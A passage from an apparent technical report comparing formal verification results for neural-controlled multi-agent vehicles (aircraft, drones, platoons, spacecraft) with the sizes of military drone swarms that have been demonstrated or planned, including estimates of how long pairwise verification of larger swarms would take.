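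Akintunde and colleagues check whether one pilot has a strategy that puts the aircraft more than 100 ft apart after a given number of seconds, whatever the other pilot does. This differs from the safety properties in ARCH because a positive answer means only that the pilot can reach a safe position, not that every permitted choice leads there.

The number of possible choices limits how far ahead the tool can check. Each pilot has two options per second, so two aircraft have four combinations per second and about a million possible sequences over ten seconds. A third aircraft would raise the number of sequences to about a billion. VenMAS can put different sequences into separate programs and solve them in parallel, but this does not reduce their number.

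The same group proved in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* that reachability is undecidable for systems of this kind too, so a limit on the number of steps is unavoidable in general. Kouvaros's 2023 overview of the group's work, *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, names scalability as the main remaining challenge.

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use the same two-aircraft scenario but treat it as a game. Their program calculates strategies for the two pilots such that neither would gain by changing strategy alone. In the largest version, each pilot's trust in the advisories can change at random.

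| Seconds | States in the game | Time to build the game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 3,174 | 4.4 s |
| 4 | 36,639 | 1,497 s |

Adding a fourth second to the game multiplied the number of states by almost 12 and the building time by 340. This happened even though the calculation starts from a single exact state, so it only runs the networks on individual inputs and never has to bound their outputs over a range of inputs. Real networks provide the advisories, but the program calculates the pilots' decisions, so the result does not show how a trained policy would behave. In the four-second games, pilots following the calculated strategies ignored 20 to 25% of the advisories.

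Related work on such games also focuses on two agents. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) considers two agents with opposite goals, such as two vehicles looking for parking spaces. The method allows more agents only if they form two opposing coalitions. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) consider one agent with incomplete information and another that is fully informed. Their examples are a pursuit game and a game between a vehicle and a pedestrian.

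### Up to four agents with memory

The methods described so far assume that a network's output depends only on its current input. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends exact checking to recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. A drone might use such a network to store where it last detected a target.

The test has two or four agents that should spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, and has a network with two recurrent layers of eight neurons. The initial set is wide because each agent can start anywhere in a square that also contains all the landmarks.

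Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one, with time limits of up to nine steps. Neither kind of property concerns collisions, although the agents' task includes avoiding them. Most of the properties checked were false. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

To save time, the tool first quickly computes a range for each neuron. If the range shows that a neuron is always on or always off, the exact calculation doesn't need a switch for it. In a test with a single lunar lander and a network of 64 recurrent neurons, this made a ten-step check about four times faster than an earlier exact method.

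Hosseini and colleagues also proved that one of their networks keeps a single pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. They did not attempt proofs without a time limit for systems with several agents. Their results apply to the actual networks, but the tool needs equations of motion made up of linear pieces, so it must approximate any curved ones.

### Checking a decision tree in place of the network

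Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, report on groups of three, five and seven simulated drones. The drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange short coded messages and have 200 steps to find three targets. At each step, a drone either stays in place or moves in one of four directions, which is much simpler than real flight.

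Farooq and Iqbal train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a drone's situation, to copy the choices of each drone's neural network. With five drones, the trees have about 1,800 questions each and choose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. They then check the trees, rather than the networks themselves, using PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour, which calculates the probability of events such as a collision.

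| Drones | Agreement between tree and network | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.2% | 18 min |
| 5 | 97.9% | 52 min |
| 7 | 96.8% | 3 h 46 min |

PRISM examines one pair of drones at a time, with a random process standing in for the others. Farooq and Iqbal estimated the probabilities for that process from 1,000 simulated missions. They then added up the collision probabilities for all pairs, which gives an upper limit on the group's collision probability as long as the pair probabilities are correct.

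For five drones, the model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3% per mission, below the required limit of 1%. A limit on probability is weaker than the properties in ARCH, which have to hold in every case. The calculation also assumes that the drones start at random positions, so it does not cover an unfavourable starting formation.

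The proof covers the trees and the estimated neighbours, but not the networks. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case formula that adds the disagreement rate to the calculated probability once for each step. For five drones, this comes to 0.3% + 200 × 2.1%, or about 420%, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing about the networks.

They therefore simulated 10,000 missions with the original networks and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the calculated 0.3%. This is good evidence that the trees are realistic under these conditions. But the link to the networks then depends on simulation, which already measures the collision rate directly.

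The margin for seven drones is less secure than Farooq and Iqbal suggest. They calculate a collision probability of 0.41% and estimate that errors in modelling the neighbours could add as much as 1.68 percentage points over the 21 pairs. The total could therefore reach 2.09%, which is above the 1% limit, although they say it would stay well below 1%. Simulation gave 0.38%, so the worst case may be far from reality.

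Farooq and Iqbal note that with ten drones, a typical collision probability of 0.03% per pair would add up to 1.35% across the 45 pairs, which exceeds the limit. They also found that 68% of the disagreements between the tree and the network occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range. A dense swarm would be in that situation more often. Farooq and Iqbal expect that groups of more than seven or eight drones will require a different way of dividing up the verification problem.

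The policy's design made a large difference, as it did in the ARCH navigation problem. When the drones exchanged continuous signals instead of coded messages, the trees matched the networks only 85 to 86% of the time, and checking took about three times as long.

### The cases compared

Some researchers train barrier certificates, which are functions that separate safe states from unsafe ones. Others rely on the agents being identical. For example, *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) considers systems with any number of agents built from the same template.

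No developer in the cases below proved that three or more neural-controlled vehicles never collide. The tests with the most agents either checked no safety property, used agents that do not avoid each other, or replaced the networks with a stand-in. VenMAS and the aircraft game use the same scenario, in which fixed rules limit what the pilots can do.

| Case | Agents | Neurons per agent | Motion | Control steps | What the tool analysed | Verdict |
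|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, 2023 | 9 | 30 | linear | 5 | the networks | none (reachable sets only) |
| Electricity grid, 2023 | 4 areas | 20 per neighbour | linear | 3 | the networks | none (reachable sets only) |
| ReBAR, stationary obstacle, 2024 | 2, of which 1 moves | not stated | linear | unlimited | the networks | verified |
| ReBAR, imitated avoidance rule, 2024 | 2 | not stated | linear | 1 | the networks | verified from some starting ranges, but not everywhere |
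| ReBAR, no avoidance training, 2024 | 10, in 45 pairs | 40 | linear | 1 | the networks | unsafe regions found |
| VenMAS, 2020 | 2 | nine networks of 315 | linear | a fixed number of 1 s steps | the networks and the pilots' options | exact answers about strategies, not general safety |
| Aircraft game, 2022 | 2 | nine networks, size not stated | linear | 2 to 4 | the networks, with calculated decisions | none (strategies from one starting state) |
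| Agents with memory, 2025 | 2 and 4 | 16 | linear pieces | limits of up to 9 | the networks | mostly falsified |
| Drones with decision trees, 2026 | 3, 5 and 7 | not stated | moves on a grid | 200 | a stand-in | collision limit met by the stand-in |

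## Multi-vehicle checks without a neural network in the loop

Verification tools can prove more about several vehicles when a conventional controller replaces the neural network. In ARCH's category for linear systems, CORA has proved that three controlled vehicles in a platoon keep their distance for an unlimited time. In an outdoor study, eight quadrotors used small onboard computers to check for collisions with each other twice a second, but that check proves nothing about their controllers. Such cases help show how much of the difficulty comes from the neural network and how much from additional vehicles.

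### Vehicle problems in ARCH's other categories

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Linear Continuous Dynamics* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for linear systems, whose rates of change are weighted sums of their state variables and inputs. A companion report by Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) covers nonlinear systems. None of the vehicles in the table has a neural network.

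| Problem | Vehicles present | Controlled | State variables | Horizon | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, link fails at any time, limit −50 m | 4 | 3 | 9 | 20 s | 7.8 s | 22 s |
| Same, limit −42 m | 4 | 3 | 9 | 20 s | 25 s | 180 s |
| Platoon, link fails at fixed times, limit −42 m | 4 | 3 | 9 | 20 s | 3.1 s | 0.05 s |
| Same, limit −30 m | 4 | 3 | 9 | 20 s | 4.0 s | 63 s |
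| Platoon, link fails within a time window, limit −50 m | 4 | 3 | 9 | unlimited | 162 s | no result |
| Rendezvous, linear, no abort | 2 | 1 | 4 | 300 min | 52 s | 1.1 s |
| Rendezvous, linear, abort at any time up to 240 min | 2 | 1 | 4 | 300 min | 239 s | no result |
| Rendezvous, nonlinear, abort at 120 to 150 min | 2 | 1 | 4 | 200 min | 37 s | 61 s |
| Traffic scene, nonlinear | several | 1 | 10 | about 3 s | 152 s | 32 s |

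Ben Makhlouf and Kowalewski (2015) proposed the platoon problem in *Networked Cooperative Platoon of Vehicles for Testing Methods and Verification Tools*. The vehicles exchange data over a network that can fail. In the competition's version, three controlled vehicles follow a leader, whose acceleration is an input to the model. The motion follows one set of linear equations while the network works and another while it is down.

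The property sets a lower limit for each of the three gaps. The limits are negative because of the choice of coordinates, and −30 m is the strictest. Tightening the limit from −50 to −42 m made JuliaReach eight times slower with the same number of vehicles, because it had to compute more precise sets.

If the link can fail at any moment, a tool cannot follow every possible sequence of failures separately, so both tools use a single set of equations whose coefficients can vary within ranges that cover both a working and a failed link. To cover unlimited time, CORA's developers enlarged the reachable set at 50 s by 1% and checked that the platoon later returns to this enlarged set, which means that all later states lie in sets the tool has already computed.

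The neural platoon of Gates and colleagues has more vehicles, but its time horizon is only half a second. RWTH Aachen's *H2-based N-vehicle platoon* provides larger conventional platoons as test problems, with model files for five and ten vehicles behind a leader, but the competition does not use these files.

### Why linear systems scale so well

The linear category also contains much larger non-vehicle systems. CORA solved a problem with 5,000 state variables in 27 s. The evaluation server generates these problems randomly, so developers cannot tune their tools to them in advance. At three variables per vehicle, 5,000 variables would describe a platoon of more than 1,600 vehicles. In a problem about heat flowing through a block, CORA handled 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes.

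This is possible because the effects of different starting states add up in a linear system. A tool can therefore move a whole zonotope forward in time by matrix multiplication, with very little error and without splitting it. Effects don't generally add up this way in a neural network, whose response to two changes together may differ from the sum of its responses to each.

For comparison, the joint calculation for five neural-controlled vehicles took more than 11 hours for five control steps, with only 15 state variables. The methods differ, so the ratio of the times does not measure how much time the network adds. But linear systems with far more variables take seconds, so the 11 hours cannot be due to the number of variables.

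A real platoon of 1,600 vehicles might still be harder than the random problem. The random systems are strongly damped, so early errors fade quickly. The heat problem has a very narrow initial set, because its only unknown is the starting temperature, which is the same across the whole heated region.

Nonlinear systems can take a long time to verify even without a neural network. Geretti and colleagues include a problem with two coupled oscillators, which has four changing variables and an uncertain coupling strength. The tool CORA had to split the initial set into 13 parts and took 571 s, while Ariadne did not finish in a reasonable time. JuliaReach took 0.4 s, so the time needed to verify such interactions depends heavily on the tool.

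### Rendezvous with and without a neural network

The rendezvous problem resembles the neural spacecraft docking problem that no tool has fully verified. Its linear version has as many vehicles and state variables as docking and uses the same kind of equations. The docking figures below come from Sasaki and colleagues.

| | Linear rendezvous, no abort | Neural docking |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | conventional | neural network |
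| Starting position, range on each axis | 50 m | 36 m |
| Starting speed | zero | up to 0.396 m/s |
| Horizon | 300 min | 40 s |
| CORA | verified, 52 s | unknown, 95 s |
| JuliaReach | verified, 1.1 s | unknown |

The proof for the conventional controller covers a period 450 times as long as the proof for the neural network. The network probably accounts for part of the difference, but the two proofs also check different properties. The rendezvous speed limit applies only within 100 m of the target, by which time the controller has slowed the spacecraft. The docking limit applies from the start, when some states have almost no margin.

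The rendezvous speed limit is also easier to check than the docking limit. It confines the two velocity components to a circle, which the tools replace with a slightly smaller octagon whose sides are each a linear condition. The docking limit varies with distance, so a fixed octagon is not enough.

Uncertainty about when the spacecraft aborts its approach also lengthens verification, even with the same number of vehicles. CORA took 11 s if the abort came at exactly 120 minutes, but 239 s if it could come at any time in the first 240 minutes. JuliaReach had no result for the wider range.

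### Traffic scenes with one controlled car

The traffic problem contains several vehicles, but the tools compute a reachable set for only one of them. Kochdumper, Gassert and Althoff (2021) introduced the problem in *Verification of Collision Avoidance for CommonRoad Traffic Scenarios*, using a database of scenarios for testing automated driving. A conventional controller keeps a car close to a planned path despite disturbances and measurement errors. Five state variables describe the car and five describe the planned path.

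The tool first computes the area the car could occupy at each moment. A separate program then checks whether this area overlaps the road boundary or another vehicle. The other vehicles follow known paths, so adding one requires only more overlap checks and does not change the joint state. The proof does not cover other drivers reacting to the car.

CORA verified all 100 scenarios in the original study when it used small enough time steps. The competition uses one of these scenarios. JuliaReach's time on it fell from 168 s (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) to 32 s in 2026. However, JuliaReach assumes constant disturbances, while CORA allows them to vary over time. The published times leave out the final overlap check.

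### Eight quadrotors that check each other in flight

A check during the flight can start from the vehicles' measured states and look only a few seconds ahead, so it takes much less computing than a proof before the flight.

Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested such a check outdoors in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. They used eight identical quadrotors, each with a Raspberry Pi 4 computer and a low-power radio. Every half second, each quadrotor does the following:

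1. It measures its position and velocity and adds a margin for GPS error.
2. It projects this range 4 s ahead with a simple motion model, in which the new position is the old position plus velocity times elapsed time. The result is a box that covers the whole 4 s.
3. It repeats the calculation with smaller time steps, which makes the box tighter, until it has used about 5 ms.
4. It broadcasts the box by radio.
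5. It compares its own box with each box it receives, unless the received box has expired. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

A complete check takes 500 to 520 ms on average, and the radio accounts for about 300 to 500 ms of that. CORA's proof for the single ARCH quadrotor took far longer, but it covered a neural controller and a wide range of starting states.

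Phillips and colleagues report 140 vehicle flights, including six group flights with all eight quadrotors. To force a collision, the ground station commanded all the quadrotors to fly to the same point at the same altitude. The check detected every attempt, on average 3.2 s before the collision would have happened, and the quadrotors avoided every collision.

Phillips and colleagues also give the number of attempts as 140, although each attempt involved several aircraft, so the actual number is unclear. Even 140 independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2% (at 95% confidence). The test also suits the motion model, because quadrotors flying straight towards a meeting point are easy to predict.

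### Why the check does not verify a controller

The motion model does not include the controller and assumes that the quadrotor will roughly continue its current motion, so the box does not cover everything the controller might do in the next 4 s.

Suppose a quadrotor is flying north at 5 m/s. Its box extends about 20 m to the north and, with error margins of 1.5 m and 1.5 m/s, up to 7.5 m to the east. If the controller turns it east after one second and keeps the same speed, it will be about 15 m to the east at the end of the 4 s, well outside the box. The next check will use the new velocity, but the first check's box left out positions the quadrotor could reach.

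The same check would work with a neural controller because it only needs the measured motion, which helps when a swarm's policy network is too large to verify. But the check cannot show in advance that the network will avoid dangerous situations, and it does not prove that braking will always prevent a crash. Fixed-wing aircraft also cannot stop in mid-air.

The boxes can also cause false alarms. Each one covers the full 4 s, so two boxes can overlap even if the aircraft pass through the shared space at different times. At 10 m/s, a box is at least 40 m long. Two quadrotors flying in line at that speed, 30 m apart, would trigger the alarm even though the gap between them stayed the same. A fast, dense formation would need a check that compares the aircraft's positions at the same moment.

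### The computed ceiling of 3,968 aircraft

Phillips and colleagues estimate how many aircraft one onboard computer could handle. In each period T, it must compute its own box (r), encode it (e), then decode (d) and compare (c) a box from each of the other N − 1 aircraft. This gives

N ≤ (T − r − e) / (d + c) + 1.

With T set to 0.5 s, the reported ceiling is 3,968 aircraft, based on the longest times from the first phase of the experiments. However, the times listed for that phase give a lower ceiling, and those for the second phase reduce it much further.

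| Longest time for any aircraft | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Computing its own box (r) | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Encoding it (e) | 0.016 ms | 0.0076 ms |
| Decoding one received box (d) | 0.13 ms | 0.072 ms |
| Comparing one received box (c) | 0.012 ms | 0.71 ms |
| Ceiling from the formula | 3,409 aircraft | 633 aircraft |

Rounding cannot explain the difference between 3,409 and the published figure of 3,968. Decoding and comparing a box would have to take 0.122 ms in total to give 3,968, but the longest listed times add up to 0.142 ms, which gives 3,409.

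Between the two phases, Phillips and colleagues changed how the software determines whether it has time to refine its box again. This cut the longest time for computing a box by two thirds, but the longest time for a comparison grew to about 60 times its earlier value. They give no reason for the increase. Comparisons matter more in a large swarm because each computer makes one for every other aircraft but computes its own box only once per period.

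Even the lower ceiling is far above the number of agents in any of the neural proofs. Each computer's work grows only in proportion to the size of the swarm, and every new aircraft carries its own computer. However, the ceiling is the number of boxes a computer can compare, and Phillips and colleagues did not test a swarm anywhere near that size.

### The radio as the actual limit

Phillips and colleagues stress that the radio network would fail long before the computers reached their limit. With only eight quadrotors, each received on average about 60% of the messages it should have. Eight aircraft send 16 messages per second in total, while 633 would send 1,266 and 3,968 would send 7,936. Phillips and colleagues suggest giving each aircraft its own time slot for sending, but they have not tested this.

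The check is repeated to deal with lost messages. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. This assumes the losses are independent, but a badly placed antenna could block many messages in a row and make a missed warning more likely.

A warning is useful only if it arrives before the collision, so the message delay must be subtracted from the 4 s horizon, although the published formula adds it. A typical delay of 0.5 s leaves ample time for five messages, but the longest delay in the second phase, about 2.8 s, leaves time for only three. The chance that at least one arrives then falls to about 94%, and the third would arrive 0.2 s before the collision.

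A 99% chance of a warning in each encounter is much weaker than a proof if there are many encounters. With 100 independent encounters, the chance of at least one missed warning would be about 63%.

The simulator Phillips and colleagues used before the flights modelled a perfect network, so it could not have revealed this problem. Most swarm research does not go beyond simulation. In their survey of 330 papers on swarm control, verification or task management, only 8% (about 26) included any outdoor experiments, and only 1% (about three) involved outdoor swarms of more than three aircraft. The survey covers five years of papers from four robotics and control conferences, so it leaves out journal articles and unpublished military trials.

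## Swarm sizes that armed forces have proposed, shown and used

American and Chinese organisations have reported demonstrations in which roughly 100 to 200 military drones flew as one swarm or took orders from one operator. The largest tests of verification methods for neural-controlled agents had nine and ten agents, and the collision proofs covered at most two. Military drone purchases run into the tens of thousands, but these figures do not show how many drones would fly together or react to each other.

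### Four counts that are easy to confuse

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) defines swarming as uncrewed vehicles autonomously coordinating with each other to accomplish a mission. Reports on swarms may give the number of vehicles that an armed force has bought, the number it launched together, the number that coordinated, or the number that one operator supervised.

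Suppose an army buys 10,000 drones and launches 100 of them. The drones coordinate in groups of five, and two operators supervise 50 each. A news report could truthfully cite 10,000, 100, 50 or five drones, but the drones react to each other only within their groups of five. If the 100 drones simply flew to preset targets, none would react to another, so the group size would be one.

Drones can also coordinate without a neural network. Their coordination may be scripted, with rules that programmers wrote by hand, or learned through training, or the developer may not have disclosed how the software works.

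### Perdix and OFFSET

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones, each weighing 290 g, over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense announced that the drones had made decisions collectively, adapted their formation and closed gaps in it. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, every drone communicated with every other, so all 103 coordinated. An earlier Perdix swarm, in 2015, had 20 drones.

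The department stressed that the drones were not preprogrammed, which rules out a fixed choreography like a light show's but not hand-written rules. Operators chose from a list of "plays", such as surveilling a field, and the drones worked out how to carry them out but could not change them. Neither document mentions a trained network or explains how the drones reached their decisions.

The launch count is fairly reliable because a television crew documented the test. The description of the swarm as "a collective organism" is publicity without technical content. The department also planned to produce Perdix in batches of up to 1,000, but it did not announce a swarm of that size.

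The American research agency DARPA set a higher target in its OFFSET programme, which was meant to let small infantry units use up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. Before the final experiment in November 2021, Janes reported that Northrop Grumman and Raytheon would each try to have one operator control more than 200. Northrop Grumman reached 174, while Raytheon reached 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNet's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*.

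*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), written by Northrop Grumman engineers, describes the company's system in detail. The 174 vehicles were 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. The company had more than 250 vehicles but never operated 250 at once in an official experiment, which the engineers attribute to logistics rather than technology. Northrop Grumman has an interest in presenting its product well, but the engineers break down their figure and admit a missed target, which makes the figure more credible than a bare press statement.

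The "one operator" is the person who turns the plan into commands, but other people also help run the swarm. Taranta and colleagues list four other roles: a commander who plans the mission, an engineer who monitors the vehicles and the network, a field operations officer, and support staff who recover and redeploy the vehicles.

A common estimate of how many robots one person can handle is (NT + IT)/IT, where NT is the time a robot can work unattended and IT is the time it takes to instruct it. If each instruction took 5 s, someone commanding 174 vehicles one by one would have to leave each alone for 865 s, or more than 14 minutes. In earlier studies, people managed 8 to 12 robots. Northrop Grumman's operator instead commanded groups by sketching a tactic on a map.

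Programmers write these tactics in Python, so this layer of coordination is scripted. An "overhead scan", for example, divides an area into regions and sends aircraft to each. The vehicles bid for tasks, then plan their own routes and avoid obstacles. Lower layers can still use neural networks, for example to recognise objects in camera images. Because a tactic can send vehicles to separate regions, far fewer than 174 may have had to react to each other at any moment.

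Radio communication affected safety here, as in the eight-quadrotor flights. Taranta and colleagues report that vehicles in the rival OFFSET system could communicate with their neighbours only through a central access point, and that lost connections raised the risk of collisions. In their own system, the standard messaging software failed beyond a few tens of vehicles, and they had to replace it.

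### Chinese and European demonstrations

On 20 January 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a drone swarm test by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) National University of Defence Technology. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports the claim that a single soldier can control more than 200 drones. DroneXL (2026) adds that the drones are fixed-wing aircraft and divide scouting, decoy and strike roles among themselves.

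The university reportedly developed the algorithm through extensive training in a simulator and in live flights. This makes learned coordination more likely than in OFFSET, but "training" could also mean that engineers tested hand-written rules and adjusted their settings. There is no published network size to compare with those in the proofs.

According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), CETC, a large state-owned electronics company, claims that one person can control a smaller swarm, of 96 drones, and its engineers say the drones can complete a mission together even without a signal. If the drones also lose the signals between them, each would have to infer the others' movements from its own sensors, and a proof would have to allow for larger errors in the inputs to its neural network.

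These Chinese figures are claims by the developers or state media. Several foreign outlets have repeated the figure of 200, but they all rely on the same broadcast, so they do not independently confirm it. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports on an article in which CETC's research institute warns that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

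Sweden's published demonstration is much smaller. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video in which ten quadcopters take off in formation and send images to soldiers on the ground. The largest pairwise test also had ten agents, but they were much simpler than real quadcopters.

| Demonstration | Built or flown in total | Launched together | Coordinating | Under one operator | Coordination |
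|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, US, 2016 | over 670 | 103 | 103 | not stated | fixed plays, otherwise undisclosed |
| OFFSET, Northrop Grumman, US, 2021 | over 250 | not stated | not stated | 174 | scripted tactics |
| OFFSET, Raytheon, US, 2021 | not stated | not stated | not stated | 130, plus 30 simulated | automatic task assignment, method undisclosed |
| National University of Defence Technology, China, 2026 | not stated | not stated | over 200 (claimed) | over 200 (claimed) | reportedly trained, method undisclosed |
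| CETC, China, 2026 | not stated | not stated | 96 (claimed) | 96 (claimed) | undisclosed |
| Sweden, 2025 | not stated | 10 | not stated | not stated | undisclosed |

### Plans and purchases

The Pentagon announced its Replicator initiative in August 2023 to field thousands of low-cost uncrewed vehicles within two years. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) puts the cost at about $1 billion over those two years. Hicks, who launched the initiative as deputy defence secretary, said in January 2025 that it was on track, but by that summer its former director spoke only of "hundreds of drones" delivered and thousands more on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025).

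Even the full number would have been a count of vehicles rather than the size of a swarm. The Congressional Research Service says Replicator could lead to swarming, but that this would probably require further advances in artificial intelligence or communications. The second round of purchases emphasised software for coordinating different kinds of vehicles. Hicks and Sherman describe this as a fleet working together across air, land and sea, but give no swarm size.

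Later purchases are far larger. The Drone Dominance Program buys cheap one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports about 30,000 ordered after the first competition, about 60,000 more planned after the second, and a goal of over 200,000 by 2027. Operators flew 1,858 sorties in total in the second competition, but most or all of these flights could have involved only one drone each.

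Announced totals can also mix different kinds of equipment. The Pentagon said in November 2026 that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), these were more than 24,000 defences against drones, about 1,300 attack drones and just over 100 surface or underwater vessels.

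DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Replicator's successor, for the 2027 financial year, compared with $225.9 million the year before. A budget request is good evidence of what an administration wants, but Congress may approve less, and nobody can calculate a swarm size from it.

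The project closest to swarm control is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet. The Pentagon opened a $100 million prize competition for it in January 2026. Newsroom America's November update, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), includes no figure for the number of vehicles, and the results will become public only when the competition ends. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

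Programs have fallen short of their planned numbers wherever both the plan and the outcome are public. OFFSET aimed for 250 vehicles and demonstrated 174, and Replicator aimed for thousands and delivered hundreds by its deadline. Proposed sizes are therefore weak evidence of how many vehicles a verification tool will soon need to cover.

Chinese military writers also propose winning through quantity, with large swarms of cheap drones, in a March 2026 *PLA Daily* article summarised by the Army War College. They cite Lanchester's square law, a simple combat model in which a force's strength grows with the square of its number of units. In that model, doubling a swarm from 100 to 200 drones makes it four times as strong. The doubling also roughly quadruples the number of pairs of drones to verify, from 4,950 to 19,900.

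### Use in combat

Combat figures are the hardest to compare with proofs. For Ukraine, the Congressional Research Service cites observers' estimates of as many as 10,000 low-cost uncrewed vehicles a month. That averages about 330 a day across the whole war, but it doesn't show how many flew together. As an outside estimate, it is also less certain than a buyer's delivery figure.

The same problem arises with Russia's use of drones. Hicks and Sherman mention that Russia bought drones from Iran to attack Ukraine, but neither a purchase nor even a large salvo shows that the drones coordinated. A hundred drones flying separate preset routes can overwhelm air defences without exchanging messages.

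DefenseScoop reported in April 2026 that drone swarms were appearing in conflicts in the Middle East and elsewhere, but did not give their sizes. Journalists often call any large group of drones a "swarm", so the word alone does not show that the drones reacted to each other. Comparing a combat swarm with a verified group would require knowing how many drones exchanged data in one attack and what software determined their actions.

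### Agent counts beside the proofs

Perdix had about ten times as many agents as the ten-agent pairwise test, and Northrop Grumman's swarm had about 19 times as many vehicles as the nine-vehicle platoon. These ratios understate the gap between the proofs and the military swarms, because neither the pairwise test nor the platoon test proved that its agents avoid collisions.

The ratios exaggerate the gap in another respect, because they compare neural-controlled agents with vehicles present, and none of the demonstrations in the table has a confirmed count of vehicles steered by a network. Northrop Grumman's tactics are scripted, so someone verifying them would start with tools for conventional software and controllers. The comparison indicates how large a proof would have to be if a network took over control of a swarm that size.

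### How long pairwise verification would take

Published times for pairwise verification are the easiest to extend to larger groups. The ten-agent test took about 320 s per pair. At that rate, checking all the pairs among n agents one after another would take about 320 × n(n − 1)/2 seconds.

| Agents | Comparable case | Pairs | One computer | 100 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | pairwise test | 45 | 4 h | 5 min |
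| 100 | | 4,950 | 18 days | 4.4 h |
| 103 | Perdix | 5,253 | 19 days | 4.7 h |
| 174 | Northrop Grumman in OFFSET | 15,051 | 56 days | 13 h |
| 200 | Chinese university test | 19,900 | 74 days | 18 h |
| 250 | OFFSET target | 31,125 | 115 days | 28 h |
| 1,000 | | 499,500 | 5 years | 18 days |

The last column shows that the long times are partly due to hardware. An armed force could afford 100 computers, and with them it would get an answer for 100 drones the same day.

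Identical agents would reduce the work further, because one calculation might cover every pair. A mixed swarm needs one calculation for each pair of types. Quadcopters, fixed-wing aircraft and ground vehicles make six pairs, including pairs of the same type, which would take 32 minutes at 320 s each.

The number of pairs to check also falls if each agent reacts only to near neighbours. With six neighbours each, 100 agents have 300 interacting pairs, which would take about 27 hours to check on one computer, and 1,000 agents have 3,000, which would take 11 days. But neighbours change during a flight, so unless the drones are identical, any two that could become neighbours still need a check. Perdix drones all communicated with each other, so this reduction would not apply to them if those messages affected how they moved.

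Other factors make the estimate too low. In the test, the time per pair rose by about 15 s for each added agent, probably in part because each network's input grew with the group. If this rate continued, a pair would take about 28 minutes in a group of 100, and all the pairs would take 96 days instead of 18. For 1,000 agents, the total would be about 240 years instead of five. Five measurements on small groups cannot establish such a trend, but they don't support assuming a constant 320 s either.

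The estimate is also optimistic because the test used linear motion and tiny networks. The earlier illustration for two interacting ARCH quadrotors gave about 41 days per pair. At that rate, the 4,950 pairs in a 100-quadrotor swarm would take more than 550 years on one server. For the same number of agents, the estimates therefore range from 18 days to more than 550 years, depending on the vehicle and the method.

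Either figure is only the time needed to attempt the proof, which could still fail.

### Mission length and horizon

A Perdix drone could fly for more than 20 minutes. Northrop Grumman sustained its swarm operations for up to 3.5 hours, according to C4ISRNet, although individual vehicles had limited batteries and support staff could redeploy the vehicles. In the Pentagon's second drone competition, Harper reports, all 11 models that operators tested at long distance reached 15 km, which takes five minutes even at 50 m/s.

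Most of the neural proofs cover seconds to tens of seconds. The ARCH quadrotor's proof covers 5 s, or 50 control steps of 0.1 s each. With steps of the same length, a 20-minute Perdix flight would have 12,000 steps, 240 times as many, and a 3.5-hour flight would have 126,000.

A developer can repeat a 5 s proof 240 times only if the states at the end of each run lie inside the initial set of the next. The ARCH quadrotor starts within 0.4 m of altitude zero and finishes at about 1 m, so its proof cannot be repeated.

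Five seconds may still be long enough for a single encounter. Two Perdix drones flying straight at each other at 40 to 60 knots each would close a gap of 200 to 300 m in that time. A proof that covered every way two drones could enter such an encounter would be useful however long the mission lasted. But it would need a much wider initial set than the existing proofs use, and would have to allow for a third drone arriving before the first two had passed each other.

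## Policy networks proposed for military swarms and air combat

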